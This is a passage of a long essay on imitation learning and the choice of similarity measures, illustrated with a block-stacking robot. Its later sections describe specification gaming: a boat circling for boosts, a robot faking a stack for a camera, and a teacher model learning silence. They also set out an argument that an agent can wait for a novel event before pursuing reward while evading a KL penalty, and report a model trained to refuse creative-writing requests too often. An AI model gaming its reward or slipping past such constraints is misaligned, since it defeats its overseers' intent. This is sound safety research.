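Engineers usually apply the Wasserstein distance by replacing the distinguisher with a critic, a network that scores each behaviour. The critic's scores for two behaviours can differ by at most the distance between them. GAIL's reward for a slow stack was minus infinity, but with the first choice of distances the critic must score a slow stack within 1 point of a quick one. When the robot fails more than 5% of the time, the best critic scores a collapse 9 points below a slow stack, which pushes the failure rate down. When it fails less often than that, the best critic scores a collapse 10 points above a slow stack, which pushes the rate back up.

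*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) argues for the Wasserstein distance over f-divergences because it is smooth and uses the geometry of the state space. But engineers can adopt a geometry without realizing it. Zhu and colleagues point out that the usual way of limiting the critic's scores ties the method to straight-line distance between states.

Learning the ground cost from data doesn't avoid the choice either. Sinkhorn Imitation Learning, which Zhu and colleagues describe, trains the features used to measure distance so that they separate the imitator from the expert as much as possible. For the block-stacking robot, the features that do this best would put slow stacks and collapses equally far from quick stacks, so every robot that fails at least 5% of the time would tie again.

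### Treating two outcomes as one

A simpler repair is to merge quick and slow stacks into a single outcome, a finished pile. The person now finishes the pile 95% of the time and drops it 5% of the time, and the robot can do exactly the same. When it does, both KL divergences are zero, and no distinguisher that sees only the outcome can do better than chance. Match probability becomes 0.95 − 0.9a, where a is the robot's failure rate, so it is highest for a robot that never fails. If the person also deletes the failures, a robot that always finishes the pile scores best on all of these measures.

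Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used the same idea when they hid from the distinguisher which hallway their simulated ant was in. It works whenever the designer knows which differences to ignore. Ignoring speed makes sense for stacking blocks but not for braking a car, where taking 10 seconds instead of 3 can be fatal. Merging also gives everything in the group the same score, so a robot that finishes the pile but knocks a cup off the table scores as well as one that leaves the cup alone, even if the person it imitates never touched the cup.

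### Choosing which features to match

In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (2016), Jessica Taylor considered how to build such choices into an imitator's training. People often care about some aspects of a person's behaviour more than others, and copying every aspect is wasteful. She suggested, among other things, moment matching, which means copying only the averages of chosen features. For example, if a person answers questions with numbers, a model can predict the mean and variance of the answers and draw its own from a bell curve with those values, ignoring any other pattern in the person's answers.

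How the block-stacking robot behaves depends on which feature of the person's performance we match. If we match the average success rate, the robot fails 5% of the time. If we match the average duration, which is 2.95 seconds for the person, the robot reaches that average by failing in 88% of its trials and stacking slowly in the other 12%.

To match both features, we have to decide how much weight to give each. Suppose we add the squared gap in success rate to the squared gap in average duration. The robot that minimises the total fails 87% of the time if we measure duration in seconds, and 6.5% of the time if we measure it in minutes. Zhu and colleagues warn of a related problem with ground costs that combine different units, such as joint angles and positions, and advise rescaling the components so that none dominates.

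Taylor also suggests adding scoring rules together. A proper scoring rule is one on which a predictor does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. The sum of two proper rules is also proper, so a designer can reward an imitator both for predicting the person's actions and for matching chosen averages. However, this guarantees only that an exact copy scores best and doesn't determine how inexact copies rank. If we add the squared gap in success rate to the forward KL of a robot that sometimes stacks quickly by luck, the best-scoring robot fails about 19% of the time, or about 8% if we multiply the gap by ten.

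Her less trivial example of moment matching is a variant of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The predictor proposes a reward function and models the person as pursuing it with some random error. It adjusts the reward function until the person's recorded actions are likely under that model, and the imitator then pursues the same reward with the same kind of error. If the only feature is whether the pile is finished, the robot stacks slowly about 95% of the time.

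Taylor was unsure whether this was safe. A selective measure lets an AI do a task differently from a human, and the AI may be acting dangerously where it does. She hoped that a crude model of the person, such as the one in the reward example, would not lead to extreme solutions that satisfy the measure in an unintended way. She wanted to see whether this kind of imitation could lead to dangerous behavior in a realistic case.

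### The star that the agent cannot collect

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed matching features in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. If the imitator's features then have the same averages as the human's, it earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

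In the method described in Christiano's Arbital post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a classifier looks for a weighted sum of features that separates the human from every policy the agent has tried so far. The agent then learns a new policy that scores well on that sum, and the process repeats until the classifier can no longer separate them. Abbeel and Ng called the weighted sum a reward function, but stressed that it need not be the reward people actually care about. They also assumed that the agent can maximise any such sum as well as the human can, so the process always ends with a match.

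Christiano's example does not rely on that assumption. An agent is learning to play a video game from a human, and the score is one of the features. The human sometimes collects a star, which the agent cannot learn to do. The classifier may then learn that any player who collects a star is human. An agent trained on this rule chases stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human.

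If the agent already matches the human's average score, stars are the only difference between them, so the classifier puts all its weight on stars and none on points. The agent can then play badly without losing any reward. Its low score would give the classifier a new difference to use in the next round, and an engineer who kept all the earlier policies could still pick the one closest to the human's averages. That would recover the good player here, but only because it matches the human on points. If the agent could sometimes get a star by giving up its points, the choice would again depend on how many points a star is worth.

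The block-stacking robot fails for a similar reason. Its measure of similarity rewards speed, and pursuing speed leads it away from finishing the pile.

### Different bodies and different speeds

Roboticists have long faced this choice, which they call the correspondence problem, because a robot's body is rarely the same as its teacher's. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) describes it as finding actions for the learner that produce behaviour similar to the expert's, given their different bodies and a defined measure of similarity. The measure therefore has to be supplied before the problem can be solved. The researchers created mismatched pairs by locking some of the joints on a copy of the expert's arm.

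*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) summarises Chrystopher Nehaniv's *Nine Billion Correspondence Problems* (2007), whose title refers to the many adjustments a learner may have to make. Nehaniv's discussion raises the questions of what should match, which aspects must be similar and which can differ. *DIRIGENt* (2025) distinguishes methods that copy the demonstrator's goals from methods that copy the whole movement. For the block-stacking robot, copying the goal means stacking the blocks slowly.

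Some differences between bodies are regular enough for a robot to learn a correction. In *Skeletal Feature Compensation for Imitation Learning with Embodiment Mismatch*, Hudson, Warnell and colleagues (2021) trained simulated humanoid robots to walk by observing people, with a learned transformation that compensates for skeletal differences. This helps when limbs differ in length, but someone still has to choose skeletal features as the basis for comparison.

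Zhu and colleagues suggest the Gromov–Wasserstein distance for cases where nobody can say how far a human movement is from a robot movement. It needs only the distances among the human's behaviours and among the robot's, and it looks for a pairing that preserves them. This is too weak for the block example, where the person and the robot each have two behaviours and the distances don't show which of the robot's two is the success. A robot that fails 95% of the time therefore gets the same score as one that fails 5% of the time.

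Differences in speed have caused problems even for methods built on the Wasserstein distance. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* examines robots that learn from one video by matching its frames to frames of their own attempts. Each frame gets an equal share of the probability, and the robot gets more reward when its frames are closer to the ones they are matched with. Because the matching ignores order, a robot that does the steps backwards can get as much reward as one that does them in the right order.

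Two existing fixes also have flaws. Dynamic time warping matches frames in order, but a robot can earn a high reward by stopping at an intermediate step until the last few frames. TemporalOT allows matches only between frames at roughly the same point in each video, which assumes the robot and the demonstrator work at the same pace.

The paper's own method, ORCA, rewards the robot for going through the demonstrated steps in order, at any speed. It estimates the probability C(t, j) that by time t the robot has covered the first j frames of the video in order:

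C(t, j) = max{ C(t − 1, j), C(t, j − 1) · P(t, j) }

P(t, j) is high when the robot's current camera image looks like frame j. The reward at each moment is the probability that the robot has covered all the earlier frames, multiplied by how closely it now matches the last frame.

The researchers tested these methods on ten simulated manipulation tasks, using videos that ran five to ten times faster than normal after the first fifth. They scored each robot by how long it kept the task completed, as a fraction of the expert's result. Plain Wasserstein matching averaged 0.04, dynamic time warping 0.01 and TemporalOT 0.11, compared with 0.50 for ORCA. In one task, a TemporalOT robot spent equal time on each step of opening a door and failed to finish.

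ORCA would probably teach the block-stacking robot to stack slowly, since stacking slowly goes through the same stages as stacking quickly. But it learns from a single video, and somebody has to choose a successful one. If that person chose a video of a collapse, the robot would learn to drop the pile.

ORCA also depends on a good measure of similarity between images. When its robots failed, they often followed the general motion but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. The researchers suspect the image comparison gives more weight to the arm's overall movement than to such details. In another task, a robot had to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. A version trained with ORCA alone moved straight to the bottle, because its arm started close enough to the stick to earn partial credit for reaching it. ORCA also fails if the video includes a step that the robot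 physically cannot perform.

### Is there a principled choice?

Christiano writes on Arbital that the problem "can't be resolved in an easy and principled way". We can easily repair the block example by merging the two kinds of stack, or by using any distance on which a slow stack is close enough to a quick one. But the designer has to know already that finishing the pile matters more than finishing it in 3 seconds, because we can't learn this from the person's record. This removes one attraction of imitation, which was that nobody had to define a good outcome.

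Still, a measure of similarity can require less knowledge than a reward. A designer who compares only the final positions of the blocks only has to judge that the time taken doesn't matter, because the demonstrations show which positions are good. This helps when the list of things to ignore is short and obvious, as it is for blocks. Zhu and colleagues recommend measures based on the physics or the goal of a task when available, and warn that a poor ground cost can produce misleading rewards.

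Similarity between pieces of text is much harder to judge. If every wrong date is 1 unit from the right one, a model that doesn't know a birthday its demonstrators always state will be off by 364/365 of a unit on average when it guesses. "I don't know" is therefore the better answer if its distance from the right date is any less than that. A measure that compared wording would probably favor guessing, since "14 March" looks more like "15 March" than "I don't know" does. Somebody has to decide that an admission of ignorance is closer to the truth than a confident error, and make similar decisions for every other kind of question.

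The commenter who proposed the Wasserstein distance guessed that the hard cases were those with no great metric, such as text answers to questions, and another participant was "pretty sure that's it." In a further reply, someone said that the human and the robot will probably always differ in some way, even when the human works by remote control. They argued that imitation then gives the AI the wrong incentives, and that it would be better to train the AI on people's evaluations of its work.

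## Can the demonstrator change to suit the imitator?

All the repairs so far change how we compare the robot with the person. Christiano's own suggestion, in his Arbital post *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is that people do a task in a way the machine can easily copy.

### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

The proposal is a game between Hugh, the human; Arthur, the imitator; and Eva, the distinguisher. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing an explanatory document, and Eva guesses who made which attempt. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to make Eva mistake its work for Hugh's. Hugh must always do the task, but he otherwise tries to make Eva mistake his work for Arthur's. In ordinary adversarial imitation, the human doesn't react to the distinguisher.

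The players continue until one of them is stuck. Either Eva cannot tell Hugh from Arthur, or Hugh cannot do the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur cannot look like Hugh.

In the block example, Hugh starts by stacking in 3 seconds, and Eva learns that a quick stack means Hugh. Arthur cannot stack that fast, but Hugh can slow down to 10 seconds. Arthur can then match him, so the best copy of Hugh is a robot that finishes the pile slowly. If Hugh still drops 5% of his slow piles, the best copy under either KL divergence also drops 5%. But Hugh has to slow down nearly every time. If he stacked slowly only a few times and quickly the rest, the best copy would drop the pile far more often than he does.

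Eva also needs to remember Arthur's earlier attempts. Suppose Arthur now drops every pile and Eva looks only at its latest attempts. Eva then recognises Arthur by the collapses, which Hugh may not copy, and Hugh gets no sign that a slow stack would help. In a companion post on Arbital, Christiano has Eva train against every strategy Arthur has used so far, because otherwise the two could keep cycling through the same strategies. If Arthur ever stacked slowly, Eva still associates slow stacks with Arthur, and Hugh can discover this and stack slowly too.

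### What the two can do in the same way

Christiano says the game can teach Arthur any task that the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can achieve. To define this, he imagines Eva sorting all the ways of doing the task into two sets, labelled "Hugh" and "Arthur". The intersection cannot do the task if Eva can learn a sorting that satisfies two conditions:

- Hugh cannot learn to do the task in any of the ways labelled "Arthur".
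- Arthur cannot learn to do the task in any of the ways labelled "Hugh".

If Eva can't learn such a sorting, the intersection can do the task. This is true for the blocks, because however Eva labels slow stacking, one of the players can fool her.

The overlap we used to score the robots contains only what the person sometimes does. The intersection is larger because it also includes what the person could do but normally doesn't, such as stacking slowly. When the person adapts to the robot, these behaviours become part of the overlap.

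But the intersection can also be much weaker than either player. In Christiano's example, Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling. Eva labels walking "Hugh" and crawling "Arthur", and neither can switch, so the intersection cannot move at all.

The scheme also needs Eva to recognise success. If Eva saw only how long each attempt took, Arthur could pass for a slow Hugh by spending 10 seconds knocking the blocks over. Hugh also has to understand Eva well enough to know what lets it tell him apart from Arthur. Christiano suggests that Hugh could learn this by trial and error from detailed feedback, or that developers could make Eva's model easy to inspect or train Eva to explain its judgements.

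Even if Hugh knows what distinguishes him from the machine, he may not be able to change it. In the video game where only the human can collect a star, he can stop collecting stars. But if the two players move through the game in different ways, he may find it hard to move like a machine. Christiano suggests that he could direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X".

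This takes a lot of Hugh's time, so Christiano would play the game only occasionally once Arthur is in use. Normally the system carries out Arthur's action. For a game, it pauses while Hugh chooses his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva then guesses which action is Arthur's, and Arthur gains or loses a point.

### Is it the worst of both worlds?

Christiano hoped to combine imitation with training a system to take actions that a person approves of. Michael Cohen, who wrote the 2025 defence of imitation with Hutter, commented that the result seemed more like "the worst of both worlds", or at least no better than imitation.

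The example of the walker and the crawler supports part of this objection. Hugh would presumably approve of Arthur crawling across a room, so training on approval could get Arthur to the other side, while meeting halfway would leave it where it started. Christiano accepts that the intersection may be significantly weaker than either player. He relies on repeated rounds to make up the difference, with Hugh getting help from AI assistants, but he is unsure how often that would work.

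But the example doesn't show that meeting halfway is worse than imitation, since a crawler trained to copy a walker doesn't cross the room either. In the blocks example, meeting halfway is much better, because the robot finishes the pile instead of dropping it. Cohen's milder claim, that meeting halfway does no better than imitation, holds when the human has no other way of doing the task that the machine could copy.

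Christiano also points out that researchers already adapt to their machines, though they don't call it that. They choose tasks that current systems can manage and demonstrate them in ways those systems can imitate.

### Teachers that train alongside their students

When the teacher is itself a neural network, engineers can retrain it to suit its student. They usually train the teacher first, with information the student won't have, and then train the student to copy it. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train the two together. At each step the teacher's objective is

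task reward − KL(teacher‖student)

so the teacher loses points wherever the student would not have predicted its action. Training also adjusts the teacher's network directly to bring its actions closer to the student's. The student sees camera images, which are slow to simulate, so a third network estimates what the student would do from the information the teacher has.

The first test used a maze with a safe path through lava. Only the teacher can tell the path from the lava. A teacher trained in the usual way takes the path, and students that copy it fail. The teacher trained with the penalty learned to walk around the outside of the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test.

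The researchers then tried a simulated drone that had to avoid pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were, while the student had only a forward-facing camera. Teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, but students trained by behaviour cloning succeeded only 5% of the time. With the new method, the teacher learned to point the camera where it was flying, and the student succeeded 46% of the time. But a version in which teacher and student shared the last layers of their networks, and the teacher ignored the student, already reached 38%, so most of the gain didn't come from the teacher's adjustment. The three training runs behind the 38% figure varied by about 11 points.

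The evidence is stronger for a robot arm that had to open a drawer. The student's success rate rose from 61% to 88% when the teacher took the student into account. Some teachers learned to reach for the handle from above, so that the arm didn't hide it from the camera. These teachers still opened the drawer every time. The penalty in the reward, which is the part most like Hugh's effort to avoid giving himself away, did not help without the direct adjustment. Students trained that way succeeded 47% of the time, and the results varied widely between runs.

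Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, call a teacher "inimitable" when it acts on information that the student lacks, so that the student can learn only an average of its actions. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two doors, each of which is correct half the time. Choosing the left door earns 2 points when it is correct, choosing the right door earns 1 when it is correct, and a wrong choice earns nothing. Only the teacher knows which door is correct, so a student that copies it picks at random and averages 0.75 points, although it could average 1 by always choosing the left door.

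Their method trains a "guider", which has the extra information, together with a "learner", which doesn't. In each round, the guider improves a little by reinforcement learning, the learner copies it, and the guider then moves back to the learner's policy. Suppose both start by choosing each door half the time. When the left door is right, the guider gains 2 points by choosing it, so it might move to 60% left. When the right door is right, it gains only 1 point, so it might move half as far, to 45% left. The learner averages the two and chooses left 52.5% of the time. The guider restarts from there, and over many rounds both drift towards always choosing left. If the learner instead copied a fully trained teacher, which would choose left 100% or 0% of the time depending on which door was right, its average would stay at 50%.

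Li and colleagues prove that if the guider moves all the way back to the learner each time, the learner improves as if it were doing reinforcement learning itself. In practice, they let the guider stay slightly ahead and also give the learner some reinforcement learning. They tested this on simulated bodies, giving the learner noisy readings and no joint speeds. The two main versions of the method generally did best. Methods that copied a teacher trained in advance did well on only two of the tasks and got worse as the noise increased.

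The method can fail if the guider gets too far ahead of the learner. On a hard memory game, both versions did worse than plain reinforcement learning. The researchers explain that when the learner's memory cannot hold the key information, a loose limit lets the guider move too far ahead for the learner to catch up.

In both studies the student lacked information, whereas the block-stacking robot lacks speed. Both studies also used a reward, which someone had to write, to keep the teacher doing the task. Christiano's scheme relies instead on Hugh already wanting to do the task.

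### Rewriting the answers for a language model

Many people write training answers for language models without knowing which model will learn from them. A program can adapt their answers afterwards. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mismatch between human and model answers with a short Python function. The model gave a log probability of −84 to the human's version and −37 to its own, which did the same thing.

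The method trains the model on its own answer if that answer is correct. If not, the model paraphrases the expert's answer, and it trains on the original only if the paraphrase is also wrong. Accuracy on school maths problems was 56.9% with this method, against 53.4% with training on the expert answers alone. On Python tasks it was 39.4% against 32.8%, and on reading comprehension 67.1% against 60.0%. The model had scored 64.7% on reading comprehension before either kind of training, so training on the expert answers alone had made it worse.

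In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a similar method on harder maths, but ask the model to study the expert's solution and then solve the problem in its own way. This gave an average accuracy of 30.3% on five tests, compared with 23.2% after training on the expert solutions. The model had already found a correct solution to 60% of the training problems, and for these the expert solution served mainly to check the answer.

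*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of how an answer is written, apart from its content. A larger model paraphrased human solutions without adding anything. On competition maths, a small model trained on the paraphrases reached 20%, against 17% with the originals, and a medium-sized one reached 37%, against 30%. These are the best scores reached during training. The test had 500 problems, so the smaller gain is only about 15 problems.

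*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method from *Mind the Gap* on three models, with less favourable results. Each model forgot less of what it already knew than when trained on the expert answers, but also learned less maths. The paper's own method trains the rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers that the model would be likely to give. The table shows the results for one of the models, which has 3 billion parameters.

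| Training answers | Maths score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| Expert's own | 21.8 | 37.3 |
| Retold by the model | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| From the trained rewriter | 21.1 | 43.2 |

Most of these methods check that the rewritten answer is still correct, much as Hugh must always do the task. Chandra and colleagues told the paraphrasing model to keep the solutions correct. Without such a safeguard, adapting to the imitator can make things worse. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes choosing, from several answers to each request, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Applied to the recordings of the person stacking blocks, this rule would keep the collapses, since the robot cannot produce the quick stacks.

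Another approach uses the model as its own teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show the model an expert's answer, then train the same model to respond the same way without seeing that answer. On a test of using software tools, the model solved 42% of the problems without the expert's answer and all of them with it. The model shown the answer was also closer to the original model than one trained directly on the expert answers, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use a related method and also report better accuracy on new tasks than with ordinary fine-tuning.

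A teacher that can see the answer may do things the student cannot copy, such as referring to the answer. In *VISTA* (2026), the teacher mentioned the answer in 63% of its responses at first and in 48% after the researchers adapted it to the student, and it solved problems as well as before. The method in *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) gives the teacher the student's partial solutions and rewards it for finishing them correctly, so it learns to help from positions the student actually reaches.

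### Leaving out what the model doesn't know

Paraphrasing changes how an answer reads but not which facts it requires, so it doesn't stop a model from guessing birthdays. *Stick to What You Know* tests a rewriting method that removes facts the model cannot recall. For each claim in a human-written answer, another model writes five questions, and the model being trained answers each one twice. The claim stays if the answers support it on at least two questions and contradict it on no more than two. If too little is left to answer the request, the method replaces the answer with a refusal.

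The researchers then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people. The first model, trained on the original answers, refused 4 times, and 36.0% of its claims were supported by evidence. The second, trained on the rewritten answers, refused 252 times, and 56.2% of its claims were supported. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, so the second model was more often right partly because it said much less. Most of its refusals concerned people about whom the first model had made things up.

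Another experiment kept fixed the numbers of answers and refusals in the training data and changed only which facts the answers contained. When the model could recall all of those facts, 51.8% of its claims in the biographies were supported. When it could recall half or none, about 39% were. Replacing human answers with the model's own unchecked answers didn't help either, as only 34.0% of its claims were supported.

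Changing the demonstrations to say "I don't know" where the model doesn't know is the closest counterpart to a person who slows down for the robot. The model can then copy them without guessing, but it also learned to refuse too often. On a test of following instructions, it turned down 30 of 541 requests, and most of the 30 were for creative writing.

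## Does adding a reward, or stopping to ask, solve the problem?

In the Arbital post about the block-stacking robot, Christiano's fallback is to have the robot maximise something. Developers could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a goal from the person's behaviour, then train the robot to achieve it. Or a human could score how well each of the robot's actions reproduces the intended behaviour, and developers could train the robot to earn high scores. Christiano called this fallback sensible, and the only response that people really understood when he wrote.

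Either option can lead the robot to stack slowly. If the rater gives a slow stack 8 out of 10 and a collapse 0, the robot does best by stacking slowly every time. Inferring a goal is less reliable, because the person's record doesn't show how much speed matters. Suppose a finished pile earns 1 point, each second subtracts c points, and a collapse takes 2 seconds. Any c below 1 fits a person who prefers a quick stack to a collapse, but the robot's 10-second stack beats a collapse only if c is below 1/8.

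A system that maximises its score also finds behaviour that scores well by mistake. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples. A program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled to hit the same boost again and again, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over. A pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

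Raters make mistakes too. If the rater watches through one camera, the robot could earn full marks by lining up the blocks so that they only look stacked. Training the robot to imitate a person would do little to encourage this trick, since the trick wouldn't make the robot more like the person.

### Staying close to the person

A natural compromise is to maximise the reward but penalise the robot for departing from the person's behaviour:

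reward − λ · KL(robot‖reference)

The reference is the behaviour the robot should stay close to, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy gives each behaviour x a probability proportional to

reference(x) · e^(reward(x)/λ)

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) calls this kind of policy a "pseudo-posterior" because the reward adjusts the reference much as evidence adjusts a prior belief in Bayesian statistics.

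If the reference is the person's own behaviour and the penalty is the reverse KL, the robot still fails every time, however small λ is and however large the reward for a finished pile. The reference gives slow stacks a probability of zero, and the reward can only multiply that probability, so it stays zero.

In practice, developers don't know the person's exact probabilities, so they use a trained imitator as the reference. Suppose that imitator stacks slowly in 0.1% of trials and drops the pile in the rest, and that a finished pile is worth 1 point. Slow stacks then outnumber collapses only if e^(1/λ) is more than 999, so λ must be below about 0.145. The share of trials in which the robot stacks slowly jumps from 13% when λ is 0.2 to 96% when λ is 0.1.

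The robot can succeed here only because the reference is an inaccurate copy of the person, but the same inaccuracy can also allow bad behaviour. For example, the imitator might also perform the camera trick once in a million trials, and the reward might mistakenly count the trick as two finished piles.

| Penalty weight λ | Slow stacks, if there is no trick | Slow stacks, if there is a trick | Camera tricks |
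|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 12.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.145 | 49.7% | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 95.5% |

When the trick is available, the robot stacks slowly in at most about a third of trials, however strong the penalty is. A penalty weak enough to allow slow stacking also allows the trick, even though the trick is initially a thousand times rarer than slow stacking.

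Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, 2024) argue that advanced systems could exploit a learned reference in this way. They note that developers commonly keep language models close to a purely predictive base model while training them on rewards. But training the base model makes only the forward KL small, so the base model may still do things that no human does, and an agent that does them equally often receives no penalty.

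Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every rule a computer could follow, giving simpler rules more weight at first and then favouring those that best predict the human. Each rule has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, then pursues the reward. Records of the human can't count against the variant, because they don't include the event. If the variant takes 20 more bits to write down, it has about a millionth of the original rule's weight. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues the reward therefore incurs a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues and however the humans would have behaved.

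More recordings hardly help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the unfamiliar road conditions that self-driving cars still encounter after training on enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on the language model Mixtral. The model played a teacher, and its reward was how positive another program rated the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When they limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the base model to 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher sometimes did this. A judge model rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

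A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behavior the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from real people than from the model of them. The researchers had set a fixed limit on divergence because an ordinary penalty was hard to tune. The agent either ignored the penalty once it found a good enough strategy or never learned anything. We would expect this if the change is as abrupt as in the block example.

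The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal strategies tend to be simple. The idealised imitator is also very different from any real model.

### Choosing among the better actions

Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit maximisation, the quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarises in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by expected reward and picks at random from the top few per cent, in proportion to how often the person takes each. If it picks from the top 10%, no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was for the person, so the expected harm from anything the reward overlooks is at most 10 times as high. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

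A quantilizer based on the block-stacker's own behaviour would pick quick stacks, which the robot can't perform. If we leave out everything the robot can't do, only collapses remain. A quantilizer based on the inaccurate imitator does much better. When it picks from the top 0.1% of the imitator's behaviour, the robot stacks slowly in 99.9% of trials and uses the camera trick in 0.1%. Under the KL penalty, the trick's 2-point reward made it more likely, but a quantilizer uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the size of the reward doesn't have that effect. The developer still has to choose the right cutoff. With the top 1%, the robot drops the pile 90% of the time, and with the top 0.001% it uses the trick 10% of the time.

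Carey states the guarantee more exactly. Suppose the reward leaves out something people care about, that the omission can only make the reward too generous, and that the human loses k on average by this hidden standard. A quantilizer that uses the top fraction q then loses at most k/q. Carey also restates Taylor's result that a strategy has no such limit if it ever takes an action the human never takes, because we can't tell from the demonstrations how bad that action might be. The human never stacks slowly, so no guarantee of this kind covers the outcome we want.

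Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, using human demonstrations. Programs that maximised the reward exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two tasks. On the third, only the strictest quantilizer, which used the top 1%, did much better than imitation.

MIRI's announcement adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each decision can be at most 10 times as likely as it would be from a human, a sequence of two decisions can be up to 100 times as likely, and a sequence of six up to a million times.

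### Using the reward where imitation fails

The methods so far balance closeness and reward in the same way everywhere. According to *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), developers often use the two in sequence instead, training a student by imitation and then continuing with reinforcement learning to make up for what imitation missed.

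Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022), in *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, trained one imitator on each of 50 recordings of people searching a virtual field for coins. None of the imitators matched the humans. After further training with a reward for each coin, 78% of the agents beat the average person and 62% beat the person they had copied. Agents trained on the reward alone did much worse with the same amount of training.

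Starting with imitation can also do harm. In Poisoned Doors, where the safe door needs a code that the teacher never uses, an imitator first learns to open the other doors. It then has to unlearn this before it can stumble on the code. Weihs and colleagues therefore use both kinds of training at once and decide between them situation by situation. Their method, ADVISOR, minimises

w · imitation loss + (1 − w) · reward loss

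The weight w on imitation is close to 1 where the student can reproduce what the teacher does, and close to 0 where it can't. To estimate w, the engineers add a second output to the student's network and train it only to predict the teacher's choices. The weight is e^(−αd), where d is the divergence between the teacher's choice and that prediction, and α is a number the engineers choose. In Poisoned Doors, the second output gives each of the three other doors a probability of one third, while the teacher gives one of them a probability of 1. The divergence is ln 3, so if α is 4, the weight on imitation is only 1/81 and the student learns almost entirely from the reward.

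This worked well in the dark mazes where pure imitation had mostly failed. ADVISOR scored 0.45 among the walls and 0.80 in the lava. Pure imitators had scored close to zero with the teachers that acted at random near the goal, but ADVISOR scored 0.31 among the walls and 0.94 in the lava with the same teachers. The second output can't predict random actions, so the student probably relied on the reward there.

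In the simulated homes, the results were mixed. When the agent knew the coordinates of its destination, it arrived in 88.2% of trials with ADVISOR, about ten points more than with reward or imitation alone. When the agent had to find an object, ADVISOR was well ahead early in training but finished at 29.9%, slightly below reward alone. Weihs and colleagues note that they tested mainly navigation and that the method still needs testing on robots that handle objects.

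The block-stacking robot might be a hard case for ADVISOR, which compares the student's choice of action with the teacher's and so detects missing information. If the robot sends its arm the same commands as the person but the arm is too slow to follow them, the second output can still predict the commands perfectly. The weight would stay near 1, and the robot would keep hurrying and dropping the pile. To avoid this, the engineers would have to compare the arm's movements instead of the network's commands.

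*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) avoids ADVISOR's second output, which takes time to train before its weights are useful, so the student can learn from the teacher immediately. But this method did poorly in the tests in *RAIL* (2026), because the imitation term still pushed the student towards actions that made sense only for the teacher. *RAIL* instead trains a teacher that doesn't rely on private information, as in the schemes where the demonstrator adapts to the imitator.

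For a humanoid robot, *CWI* (2026) combines reward and imitation more simply. The student receives the teacher's reward minus a penalty for acting differently from the teacher, and the engineers change the penalty's weight during training. When the agent has no reward signal, *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) requires the designer to specify a prior belief about the reward, including how much to penalize exploration. That belief guides the agent where the demonstrations can't, so the designer again has to supply the missing information.

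### Stopping to ask

An imitator can also leave the hard cases to a person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps many models of the demonstrator and updates its confidence in each as it sees more behaviour. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives that action. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

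Their example is an imitator that chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It considers about half a million models of how the human makes these choices. For one possible recommendation, the leading models gave probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 32,768 time steps, with about 12,300 client requests expected, it asked for help about 490 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

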